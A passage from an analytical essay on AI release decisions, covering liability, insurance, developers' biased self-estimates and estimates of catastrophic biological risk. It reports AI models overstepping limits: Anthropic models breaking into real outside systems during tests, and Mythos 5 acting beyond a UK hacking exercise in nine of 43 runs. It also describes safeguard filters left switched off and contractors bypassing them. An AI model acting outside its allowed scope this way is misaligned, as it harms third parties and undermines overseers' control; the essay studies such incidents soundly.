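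Under any of these tests, a lawsuit can expose how the developer made its decision, since plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question staff under oath. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week to launch GPT-4o a day before Google's Gemini. If the family proves this, a jury could compare the cost of a later launch with the harm that more testing might have prevented.

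Court review comes late, however. The barges in the *T. J. Hooper* case sank in March 1928, and the appeal court ruled in July 1932.

An insurer has to estimate P × L before anything goes wrong, in order to set a premium. If it covered all the harm to third parties in the hypothetical release, it would charge at least $6 billion for full release and $1 billion for restricted access, so the developer would see the difference before launch. An insurer can also inspect a company, require particular safeguards or refuse cover. But an insured company has less reason to be careful, because someone else will pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

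### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and a $2 billion precaution would remove the risk. Society's expected loss is $5 billion, so the precaution is worth taking, and Hand's test requires the company to take it. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. It therefore expects to save money by skipping the precaution, even if a court would certainly find it negligent later.

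A larger disaster widens the gap. If the harm were $5 trillion, society's expected loss would be $50 billion and the company's would still be $1 billion. Weil writes in Noema that once a harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no further financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

Ramakrishnan shows that negligence can work better than strict liability here. Suppose instead that the only available precaution costs $0.6 billion and halves the chance of the $500 billion disaster. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the company only $0.5 billion in expected payments, so the company skips it. Under negligence, the company can escape liability altogether by taking the precaution, which saves it $1 billion. After a disaster, though, either rule could make matters worse, because a company that expects a ruinous judgment may gamble on a riskier product in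 the hope of earning enough to survive.

Trout considered whether AI companies could pay a $20 billion bill, about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. In 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily have paid it. Many smaller developers could not, and Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, would probably have had to raise money from its investors. Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion in November 2026, so $20 billion now looks manageable, but that valuation depends on expected profits, and the disaster that produced the bill could wipe out much of it.

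### Harms that courts miss

Even a developer that can pay will not have to unless the victims prove that it caused their harm. They normally have to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the model, which requires an estimate of how much harm would have happened anyway. Suppose a new model raises the number of successful attacks on hospitals from 100 a year to 140, and nobody can tell which 40 are due to the model. For any one of the 140 hospitals, the chance that the model made the difference is 29 percent. None of them can show that the model was more likely than not the cause, so the developer may pay nothing.

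Causation can be hard to prove even when the victim used the model directly. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports on a suit by the parents of Bowen Wan, who cut her daily dose of the drug from 400 milligrams to zero. Her parents say that stopping the drug contributed to her death, but no court has yet tested that claim. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence whenever a model behaves in a clearly unacceptable way, such as encouraging suicide. That would make carelessness easier to prove, but plaintiffs would still have to prove causation.

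Some effects are too indirect for any court to trace. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese developers catch up, OpenAI might rush its next release and cause an accident. Weil accepts that no court would hold Meta liable for that accident.

Small losses spread over many people often go uncompensated too. If a model's errors cost ten million people $20 each, the total is $200 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer to recover $20. A class action can combine such claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes a proposed class action over the company's collection of children's data. Other harms, such as damage to an election, may give no individual a claim.

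At the other extreme, no payment can bring back the dead, and a large enough disaster could stop the courts from working. Weil's longer paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, attributes most of the expected harm from AI to catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible.

Liability can also discourage developers from looking for problems, because an internal investigation may produce evidence for plaintiffs. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because society relies on developers to discover new risks. One remedy would be extra damages for a company that fails to investigate and disclose a harm or to hire independent evaluators. Ramakrishnan doubts this would be enough and concludes that frontier AI also needs regulation before harm occurs.

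### Insurance, near misses and state-backed pools

Supporters of liability have proposed several ways to make a company face losses it could never pay. The table applies them to the $500 billion disaster, assuming that insurers charge exactly the payout they expect and charge nothing if the company removes the risk.

| Rule | Company's expected cost if it skips the $2 billion precaution | Does it take the precaution? |
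|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $1 billion | No |
| Compulsory insurance of $20 billion | $1.2 billion | No |
| Compulsory cover for all harm beyond the company's assets | $5 billion | Yes |
| Punitive damages of $5 billion for a near miss, with a 50 percent chance of one | $3.5 billion | Yes |
| Liability capped at $16 billion | $0.16 billion | No |

The insurance has to be compulsory because a company has no reason to buy cover for losses it would never pay. Trout cites evidence from environmental liability, including oil and gas drilling, that requiring insurance can improve safety. But the company in the example would need more than $100 billion of cover, over five times what the market offers, before the precaution paid for itself. Trout proposes requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks, preferably through a specialized mutual insurer owned by the developers it covers.

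Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find affordable coverage nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not deploy the model. This would give insurers much of the power of a licensing authority, although they would answer to their owners rather than to voters.

Weil also proposes charging developers for catastrophes that almost happened. In one example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. It therefore awards each victim $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation. The developer can pay these damages but could not have paid for the catastrophe.

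American courts would resist such an award. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation are constitutional. This award would be 200 times compensation. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that awards this unpredictable would give developers little guidance on which precautions to take. The method also depends on near misses being discovered. If only one such failure in four led to a judgment, the developer would expect to pay $500 million for a $2 billion risk, unless the court multiplied the award by four. Weil concedes that developers would take too much risk if near misses were unlikely.

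Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, US nuclear reactor operators must buy private insurance and, after a large accident, contribute to a shared pool. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at that amount. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends a similar mix of limited liability and compulsory insurance for AI catastrophes.

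A pool can pay victims quickly, but the table shows that a cap alone leaves the company with even less reason to take the precaution. Weil objects that the nuclear model suits an industry that knows how to operate safely, while nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government cover the losses that private insurers cannot, and charge developers according to risk. The right price would restore the incentive, but to set it, a public body would have to estimate how likely each developer is to cause a disaster, which liability was supposed to leave to the companies.

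### Lawsuits and exclusions in late 2026

In the United States, judge-made tort law still governs most harm from frontier models, though legislatures have begun to pass statutes on harms such as suicides linked to chatbots. The EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to change their laws.

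OpenAI faces the largest group of cases. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued it in June. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the eight states mainly accuse it of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. A court can decide whether OpenAI misled parents without deciding whether the benefits of a release exceeded its harms.

The private suits come closer to that question. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents injured users and their families, accuses OpenAI of negligence in three new cases, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Most of the suits concern harm to individual users or people close to them. Iowa's suit also includes a claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and the states cite the Hugging Face attack, which harmed a third party.

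Insurers are withdrawing from some AI risks. Many business policies do not mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that this silence could lead to disputed claims. Courts tend to interpret ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, which gives insurers a reason to exclude AI explicitly. By November such exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warning that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

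These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, so a customer or victim can be left with the loss while the developer pays nothing. Under Weil's proposal, a developer that could not get insurance would have to hold enough capital to cover the risk or keep the model off the market. Without such a law, the developer can release the model uninsured.

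## Whether people who gain from a project estimate it fairly

Courts, insurers, regulators and outside assessors all rely on estimates of what a release will do, and most of the figures come from the developer. Letting the developer prepare these estimates does little harm if people who gain from a project estimate its effects about as accurately as anyone else. If their estimates are biased in the project's favour, those who rely on them have to correct for the bias, and the right correction depends on its cause.

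A forecaster may deliberately distort an estimate because an accurate one would be unwelcome, but sincere optimism can produce the same error. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took about 56, although they had nothing to gain from misleading anyone.

Selection can make approved projects disappoint even when the forecasts are unbiased. Suppose a developer considers ten releases, each worth exactly nothing to society, and its estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of $1 billion. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. The developer picks the highest, which on average shows a gain of about $1.5 billion that does not exist. If true values and errors both follow a normal distribution, a decision-maker can correct an estimate x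 by moving it towards m, the average true value of comparable projects:

Expected true value = m + (x − m) × σ<sub>V</sub><sup>2</sup> / (σ<sub>V</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>e</sub><sup>2</sup>)

Here σ<sub>V</sub> is the spread of the true values and σ<sub>e</sub> is the spread of the errors. When the two are equal, the decision-maker should move the estimate halfway to the average.

The account may also leave out a whole category of effects. This error is the hardest to catch, because a critic can dispute a figure in the account but may never think of a harm it omits.

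### Public agencies and their own rules

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared predicted costs with later findings for 28 regulations, most from US federal agencies. They counted a prediction as accurate if it was within about 25 percent of the later figure. The predicted total was too high for 14 regulations and too low for three.

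An agency that wants its rule adopted has a reason to understate the cost, so these errors were mostly against the agencies' interest. The environmental and workplace safety agencies overestimated the cost per unit, such as the cost of cleaning up one tonne of pollution, about as often as they underestimated it. Their estimates of total cost were too high largely because the rules had less effect than the agencies expected, partly because some companies did not comply. That suggests the agencies overstated the benefits as well.

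The White House budget office examined both the benefits and the costs of 47 rules in *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005). The predicted ratio of benefits to costs was accurate for 11 rules, too high for 22 and too low for 14, so the errors tended to favour the agencies' own rules. But a year later Harrington examined 61 rules and found the ratio accurate for 16, too high for 21 and too low for 24. Neither sample was random, because both included only rules that somebody had later studied.

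In both reviews, the agencies got the ratio roughly right for only about one rule in four. This is strong evidence that they make errors but only weak evidence that they are biased. An AI authority that estimated costs and benefits itself would probably make large mistakes too, even with no profit at stake.

### Railways and roads

Forecasts for large transport projects are much more one-sided. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl compared the actual cost of 258 projects in 20 countries with the estimate at the time of the decision to build. Nearly nine in ten cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28 percent. In *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005), they compared forecast and actual traffic for 210 projects.

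| | Projects in the cost study | Average cost overrun | Projects in the traffic study | Average actual traffic against forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% | 27 | 51% lower |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% | – | – |
| Roads | 167 | 20% | 183 | 9.5% higher |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues blamed deliberate misrepresentation for much of the error in cost estimates. Overruns had not shrunk in 70 years, and the researchers argued that honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes. Martin Wachs interviewed American transport planners in the 1980s, and many told him that superiors or clients had pressed them to revise forecasts until a project looked worthwhile. The projects' promoters were often public bodies, which stood to gain grants, jobs and prestige.

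Other researchers dispute how much deceit the figures prove. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that selection alone can produce the same pattern, because governments tend to build the projects whose forecasts are too favourable. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) objected that planners often enlarge a project after the first estimate, so some of the extra money buys a bigger project.

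Half the road traffic forecasts were wrong by more than 20 percent, but some were too high and others too low. Rail traffic forecasts were nearly always too high. The ordinary difficulty of predicting the future cannot explain that pattern, although selection could explain part of it if rail projects needed higher forecasts to win approval.

### Who pays for drug trials

Medicine provides better evidence about interested parties, because researchers can compare studies that drug and device manufacturers paid for with studies they did not. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) made this comparison using 75 papers. Sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to report favourable results on whether a product worked, so if 50 of 100 independent studies reported such results, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies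 were also 34 percent more likely to reach favourable conclusions. The data on harms were too sparse to show whether the two groups differed.

Part of the gap may not reflect bias, since companies have reason to pay for trials of products they expect to work. Poor technique does not seem to explain the gap, because sponsored trials did about as well as others on the usual checks of quality and better on blinding. A well-run trial can still make a drug look better than it is if the sponsor compares it with too low a dose of a rival drug. Conclusions also matched results less often in sponsored studies, so some of the bias probably arose in interpreting the data.

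Some of the bias came in later, when companies and researchers decided what to publish. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, Turner and colleagues (2008) traced 74 trials in the FDA's files. The FDA had judged 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and three were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94 percent of the trials had succeeded, when the true share was 51 percent. The FDA could see the difference because companies had to give it the results of every trial.

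### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of its certification work. They act for the regulator but stay on the company's payroll. On the 737 MAX, Boeing eventually handled 79 of the 91 certification plans. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Sensors gave wrong readings before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

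Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to such a fault within four seconds. In its 2020 report on the aircraft, the House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react in a 2012 simulator test and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the agency. Boeing also had money at stake, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

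In 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the 737 MAX's software, though a jury later acquitted the only one to stand trial. The admission is direct evidence that an interested party withheld what it knew, whereas the transport and drug figures are only indirect evidence of that. The case doesn't show how often this happens, since people study the 737 MAX because it went so badly wrong.

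The regulator also made a serious mistake. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months later.

### Anthropic's missing filters

In AI it is less obvious which way a developer would shade a risk estimate. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that Dario Amodei has himself said AI companies have little incentive to be honest about risks, given the money and power at stake. It also mentions the opposite suspicion, that AI leaders exaggerate the dangers to get regulation that suits them. A developer's later corrections to its own estimates are some evidence of which way it shades them, and Anthropic has published a large correction.

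Since May 2025, Anthropic has released its strongest models with filters meant to block help with biological weapons. In August 2026, it disclosed that until April of that year these filters had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges over those eleven months. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of these vendors could not have screened out even someone seeking to make a known weapon.

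The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off the blocking and kept the traffic out of Anthropic's review systems, so routine monitoring could not have found the problem. Anthropic later used the raw transcripts to have Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises that deliberately tested the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

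Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but it raised its February risk rating for these weapons from very low to low. It admitted that the February report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and reasonably inferred that other, similar gaps were now more likely. A rating depends on how confident the company could justifiably be at the time, and in February it did not know that 50,000 people could bypass its main safeguard.

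The episode counts against self-assessment even when the assessor has good intentions. The February report was wrong because of an omission, so a reader who checked every argument in it would still have missed the problem. The error had already lasted nine months when the report came out, and it made the company's models look safer than they were.

The episode also counts in Anthropic's favour, because the company found the gap, published it, corrected its earlier rating, and said it hoped other developers would check for the same fault. The Next Web found nothing comparable from any rival about its own safeguards. We can't infer much from that about whether the rivals' safeguards are better, because a company that looks for its mistakes and reports them will seem less careful than one that doesn't look.

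An outside tip led Anthropic to discover another such problem in the same month that it closed the gap. A few contractors had used a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work, and for about two weeks that key gave access to Mythos Preview without the blocking filters. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of hearing about it.

### Other estimates that somebody later checked

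Anthropic also had to correct its count of three security incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), its search had missed a set of transcripts, which the company noticed only while assembling files for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

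These incidents matter for the company's risk ratings because its case for a low rating relies partly on noticing when a model misbehaves. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic did not notice these break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Outsiders have found misbehaviour too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations.

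When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August, it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower one. Senior staff disagreed about the change. Their disagreement became public because Anthropic had asked an instance of Mythos 5 to review a draft of the misalignment section, and published the review. The review called the draft candid overall but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and objected that the company had completely removed an informative incident. Anthropic agreed that the criticisms were fair but published the section without addressing them in more detail.

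Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel weapons, which used to cover models that could significantly help an attacker and now covers models that could substitute for scarce human expertise. Anthropic accepts that its models may give significant help, but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. The new definition may be better for judging the risk of catastrophe, but ratings under it are hard to compare with earlier ones.

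Anthropic's estimate of how much AI has sped up its research was closer to the truth. Brinsa reports that the company privately estimated a factor of just under two and thought this was more likely too high than too low. The public statement that the gain was below two therefore matched the company's best guess but left out most of the uncertainty. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

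Outsiders' estimates had been further off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised at how many people had not seen the acceleration coming, including METR's team. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Since people with no shares in Anthropic also underestimated the change, a low estimate from the company is not in itself a sign of bias.

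For benefits, the closest thing to a later check is testing what models can do. In December 2024 OpenAI said its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. The released version scored about 10 percent when the research group Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had used a different version and probably more computing power. That same month, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation reached second place on LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes. The version that people could download came 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the launch. Publishing the best of 27 scores inflates the result even if each was measured honestly, as in the example of the ten releases.

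Users also misjudge the benefits. In 2025 METR ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks, allowing AI tools on only some of the tasks. The programmers expected the tools to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed they had cut it by 20 percent, but the work actually took 19 percent longer with the tools. Economists surveyed by METR had predicted a saving of 39 percent. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still judge their effect just as poorly. In October 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that the pace of model development had improved by a factor of about two. These figures measure different things, and using the staff's estimate to value a release would give a badly wrong result.

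Most of these corrections were towards more risk or less benefit than the developer first reported. This is consistent with developers being biased in their own favour. But the pattern is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because critics mostly check flattering claims, and a search for faults in safeguards can't show that they work better than reported. There are also too few cases, nearly all of them from one unusually open company, to calculate a figure like the Cochrane review's 27 percent.

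### Preparing, reviewing and deciding

The developer can still prepare the first draft, because public agencies also forecast poorly and would know less about the model. But others should help decide which harms, platforms and release options the draft covers. Someone at a contractor vendor, for example, might have asked in February whether the filters covered the feedback platforms. The draft should also give numerical probabilities instead of words like "low", so that people can later score the forecasts. British officials raise their early cost estimates by percentages based on how far past projects overran. Nobody can make similar corrections for AI until developers have published enough numerical forecasts to compare with outcomes.

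A reviewer needs the raw records, not just the finished report. The FDA could see the missing antidepressant trials because it had all of them, and Anthropic found its fourth incident because it was collecting files for somebody else. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of that report. Reviewers with such limited access can find weak arguments, but they would have had little chance of finding a platform that the company had forgotten. It also matters who employs the reviewer, as the 737 MAX shows, and who pays for the review, as the pollution audits in Gujarat suggest.

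The developer's incentives matter more to the final decision than its forecasting errors. Suppose the developer in the hypothetical release from the first section underestimates harm by as much as the average transport project underestimated its cost. It would estimate the harm of full release at $4.7 billion instead of $6 billion, so society's $1 billion loss would look like a $0.3 billion gain. Restricted access would still look much better, with a gain of $1.7 billion. Full release would come out ahead only if the developer estimated the harm at less than half its true size. A decider who wanted the best result for society could therefore use moderately biased estimates from the developer, as long as they covered restricted access. The developer would prefer full release even if every figure were right, because it expects to pay only $0.5 billion of the harm.

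## Whether the harms and benefits can be estimated at all

The hypothetical release has a known expected harm of $6 billion, so anyone can check whether a biased estimate would change the decision. For real releases, nobody knows the true figure, and careful people with no stake in the answer can give probabilities for the most serious AI harms that differ by a factor of hundreds. The decision may then depend on who picks the number, so it is reasonable to ask whether anyone should be adding up such estimates.

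Some harms are much easier to estimate than others. Fraud leaves bank records and police reports. Cyberattacks leave fewer traces, but Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that researchers have applied to nine cybersecurity risks. The researchers split an attack into steps, estimate how each step would go without AI, use test scores to judge how much AI changes it, and combine the results. Rare catastrophes have almost no track record, so analysts have to rely on expert judgement, and nobody knows how well that works for frontier AI.

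### Anthropic's estimate for novel biological weapons

In February 2026 Anthropic described the danger from novel biological weapons as a chain of three events: somebody with resources tries to develop one, succeeds, and then uses it or lets it escape. It called each step plausible and the whole sequence highly unlikely, without giving numbers. In August, according to Mowshowitz, it put the chance that a given actor tries and the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 percent each, and the chance that a finished weapon is used at 5 to 20 percent per decade.

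| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| An actor tries | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Use within a decade | 5% | 20% |
| **All three, for one actor** | **1 in 200,000** | **1 in 500** |
| **All three, for ten actors** | **1 in 20,000** | **1 in 50** |
| Expected damage per year, if the event costs $20 trillion | $0.1 billion | $40 billion |
| Expected damage per year, if it costs $200 trillion | $1 billion | $400 billion |

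Multiplying the high ends of the ranges gives a figure 400 times larger than multiplying the low ends. Anthropic cites an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which has the same 400-fold spread but is ten times higher than the range for one actor. Mowshowitz asks how many actors the company has in mind, and about ten would explain the difference.

The damage figures in the table are rough. Anthropic says a 1 percent yearly chance of another COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. That implies a loss in the tens of trillions if it happened, so $20 trillion is a reasonable round number. Anthropic thinks a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, which would be at least $200 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year.

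The high ends of the ranges affect the estimate far more than the low ends. With ten actors and the midpoint of each range, the chance is about 1 in 260 per decade. If experts persuaded Anthropic to halve all three low ends, that chance would fall by less than a fifth, but if they persuaded it to double all three high ends, the chance would rise more than sixfold. An assessor with time to check only a few numbers should therefore start with the high ends.

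Mowshowitz thinks several of those limits are too low. He would expect a large state to try far more often than 1 to 10 percent of the time if it believed it could succeed, and he considers 5 to 20 percent per decade much too low for the probability of use, especially if that includes accidents. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* itself cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. This makes the low end of the 1 to 10 percent range hard to defend for those states, though it does not directly contradict the range, since a state can run a weapons programme without trying to make something worse than any natural pandemic.

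The steps also affect one another. If AI doubled the chance of success, and better odds led twice as many actors to try, the total risk would rise fourfold. An analyst who adjusted only the success rate would estimate a twofold rise.

These figures describe the total danger, but a release decision depends on how much danger the model adds. Results from existing tests conflict. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on a set of creative biology questions on which people with PhDs scored 0.14, but Anthropic called the test a weak signal. In a separate trial, PhD-level experts planned a difficult virology task. Their plans contained an average of 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic treats 1.8 or more as reassuring. Neither result can be converted into a probability that a weapons programme would succeed.

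Experts disagree about which evidence to trust. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too much on the idea that weapons work requires tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people cannot learn from text. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His success shows that the need for such skill is not always a barrier, but it is weak evidence of how often people fail, or of what is possible in biology, where the practical difficulties are different.

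Better evidence would take time to collect. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare expertise a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* points out that this conclusion depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Trials with qualified people are slow and expensive, and developers now release new models every few months.

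### When unlikely disasters dominate the total

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that extreme losses can swamp everything else in a cost-benefit account, even when they are very unlikely. He was writing about climate change, but the reasoning applies to any risk whose worst outcomes nobody has observed. What matters is how quickly the probability falls as the loss grows. In symbols, suppose the chance of losing more than x is

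P(loss > x) = k / x<sup>a</sup>

where k sets the overall level of risk and a sets how fast the probability falls. Now suppose there is a 1 percent chance of losing more than $1 trillion. If a is 1, a loss ten times larger is ten times less likely. If a is 2, it is a hundred times less likely.

| Size of the loss | Contribution to expected loss if a = 1 | Contribution if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | $23 billion | $18 billion |
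| $10 trillion to $100 trillion | $23 billion | $1.8 billion |
| $100 trillion to $1,000 trillion | $23 billion | $0.18 billion |

The analyst can ignore the largest losses when a is 2, but when a is 1, each row adds as much as the one before, so the total grows for as long as the analyst adds rows. Statisticians call a slowly falling probability like this a fat tail. The two cases look almost the same for losses below $10 trillion, where there might be some data, but differ enormously above $100 trillion, where there is none.

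Weitzman showed that a fat tail can follow from ignorance alone. An analyst with limited data does not know how widely outcomes can vary, and allowing for that uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely in the calculation. He also assumed that a dollar matters more to people who have lost nearly everything. Together these assumptions imply that society should give up almost anything to avoid the risk. Weitzman did not take this literally, but he concluded that the result of such an analysis can depend on where the analyst caps the loss, which cannot be determined from the data.

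William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result holds only under special conditions, including a very fat tail, strong aversion to risk, and a society that cannot learn of the danger in time to change course. Robert Pindyck added that once the analyst limits how bad a catastrophe can be, a fat tail does not necessarily justify more spending than a thin one. The argument is also hard to apply to a release decision, because a model might help to prevent a pandemic as well as cause one. Extreme outcomes can therefore appear among both the harms and the benefits, and nobody knows which tail is fatter.

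These replies work better for some AI risks than others. Society can learn and change course if a developer has restricted access to a model, but has much less chance to once the developer has published the weights. Anthropic thinks a pathogen alone, even a novel one, is very unlikely to cause human extinction, which sets a rough upper limit on the loss. For automated research, Mowshowitz quotes the company as saying that models with dangerous goals could do unbounded harm, up to humanity losing control of civilization, and that its staff have no consensus on how likely this is. An expected value for that risk would mostly reflect the cap on harm and the probability that somebody had chosen.

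### Five developers and one harm

Developers can avoid estimating the total danger by showing that their own model adds nothing to it. Suppose five developers each release a model, and any one of the models is enough to enable criminals to do the same 100 units of harm. Each developer correctly says that the harm would happen without its model and records a marginal harm of zero, so the five estimates add up to zero even though the total harm is 100 units.

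Each developer's arithmetic is correct. When each of several causes could produce the whole effect alone, the effects of removing them one at a time do not add up to the effect of removing them all. If the five developers decided together, or one regulator decided for all of them, the same calculation would give a marginal harm of 100.

The argument is sound when the other models are already available and nobody can withdraw them. If four developers have published their weights, the fifth cannot prevent the harm by holding back. Anthropic builds this condition into its policy, which defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument about the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. (The policy also requires extra approval when such an argument plays a major role.)

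The argument becomes circular when the other models' releases are only forecast. If each developer releases because it expects the others to, all five releases happen and every forecast comes true. Forecasts that the others will hold back can also come true, because no developer then has this excuse for releasing. A developer cannot treat its rivals' behaviour as fixed when that behaviour depends on its own.

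How much harm a developer prevents by holding back a model depends on how its rivals respond. Suppose that harm totals 100 units if any of five developers releases. If one holds back and each of the other four has an independent 50 percent chance of releasing, the chance that none releases is about 6 percent, so holding back prevents about 6 units of harm on average. If a public decision to hold back lowers each rival's chance to 20 percent, the chance that none releases rises to about 41 percent, and the developer prevents about 41 units on average. Both figures are zero if we assume that all four rivals will release anyway.

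Even if rivals are certain to release similar models, the first developer to release adds the harm done before they catch up. If the models would do 100 units of harm a year and the rivals are six months behind, that is 50 units. A leading developer's work may also help rivals catch up sooner, and Anthropic accepts that its own may do this. To the extent that Anthropic's earlier releases led to a rival's model, Anthropic cannot use that model to excuse those releases.

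One could instead assign each of the five developers an equal share of 20 units. These shares add up to the actual harm, so they are useful for dividing compensation among the developers. They are a poor guide to whether one developer should release a model, because withholding it would prevent either none of the harm or all of it, depending on what the others do. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. On this view, a developer may have acted irresponsibly even if the marginal harm of its release is zero.

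In its February report, Anthropic used a measure of absolute risk that avoids much of the problem. It estimated how much risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. In the example, each developer would answer 100. Publishing both figures would show readers how much a developer can change the risk alone and how much developers could change it by agreement.

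### The benefits of one release

The same arithmetic applies to benefits, as the example of the rival's launch in the first section showed. A developer can compare marginal benefits with marginal harms, or the industry's total benefits with its total harms. If it compares total benefits with a marginal harm of zero, it will always approve the release.

Most published estimates of the benefits cover AI in general. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI was worth $97 billion to American consumers in 2024, beyond what they paid for it. They asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up these tools for a month, then multiplied the average answer, about $98, by 82 million users and 12 months. The figure leaves out businesses and other countries, and far more people use AI now. It also depends on people's answers to a question they had probably never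 considered.

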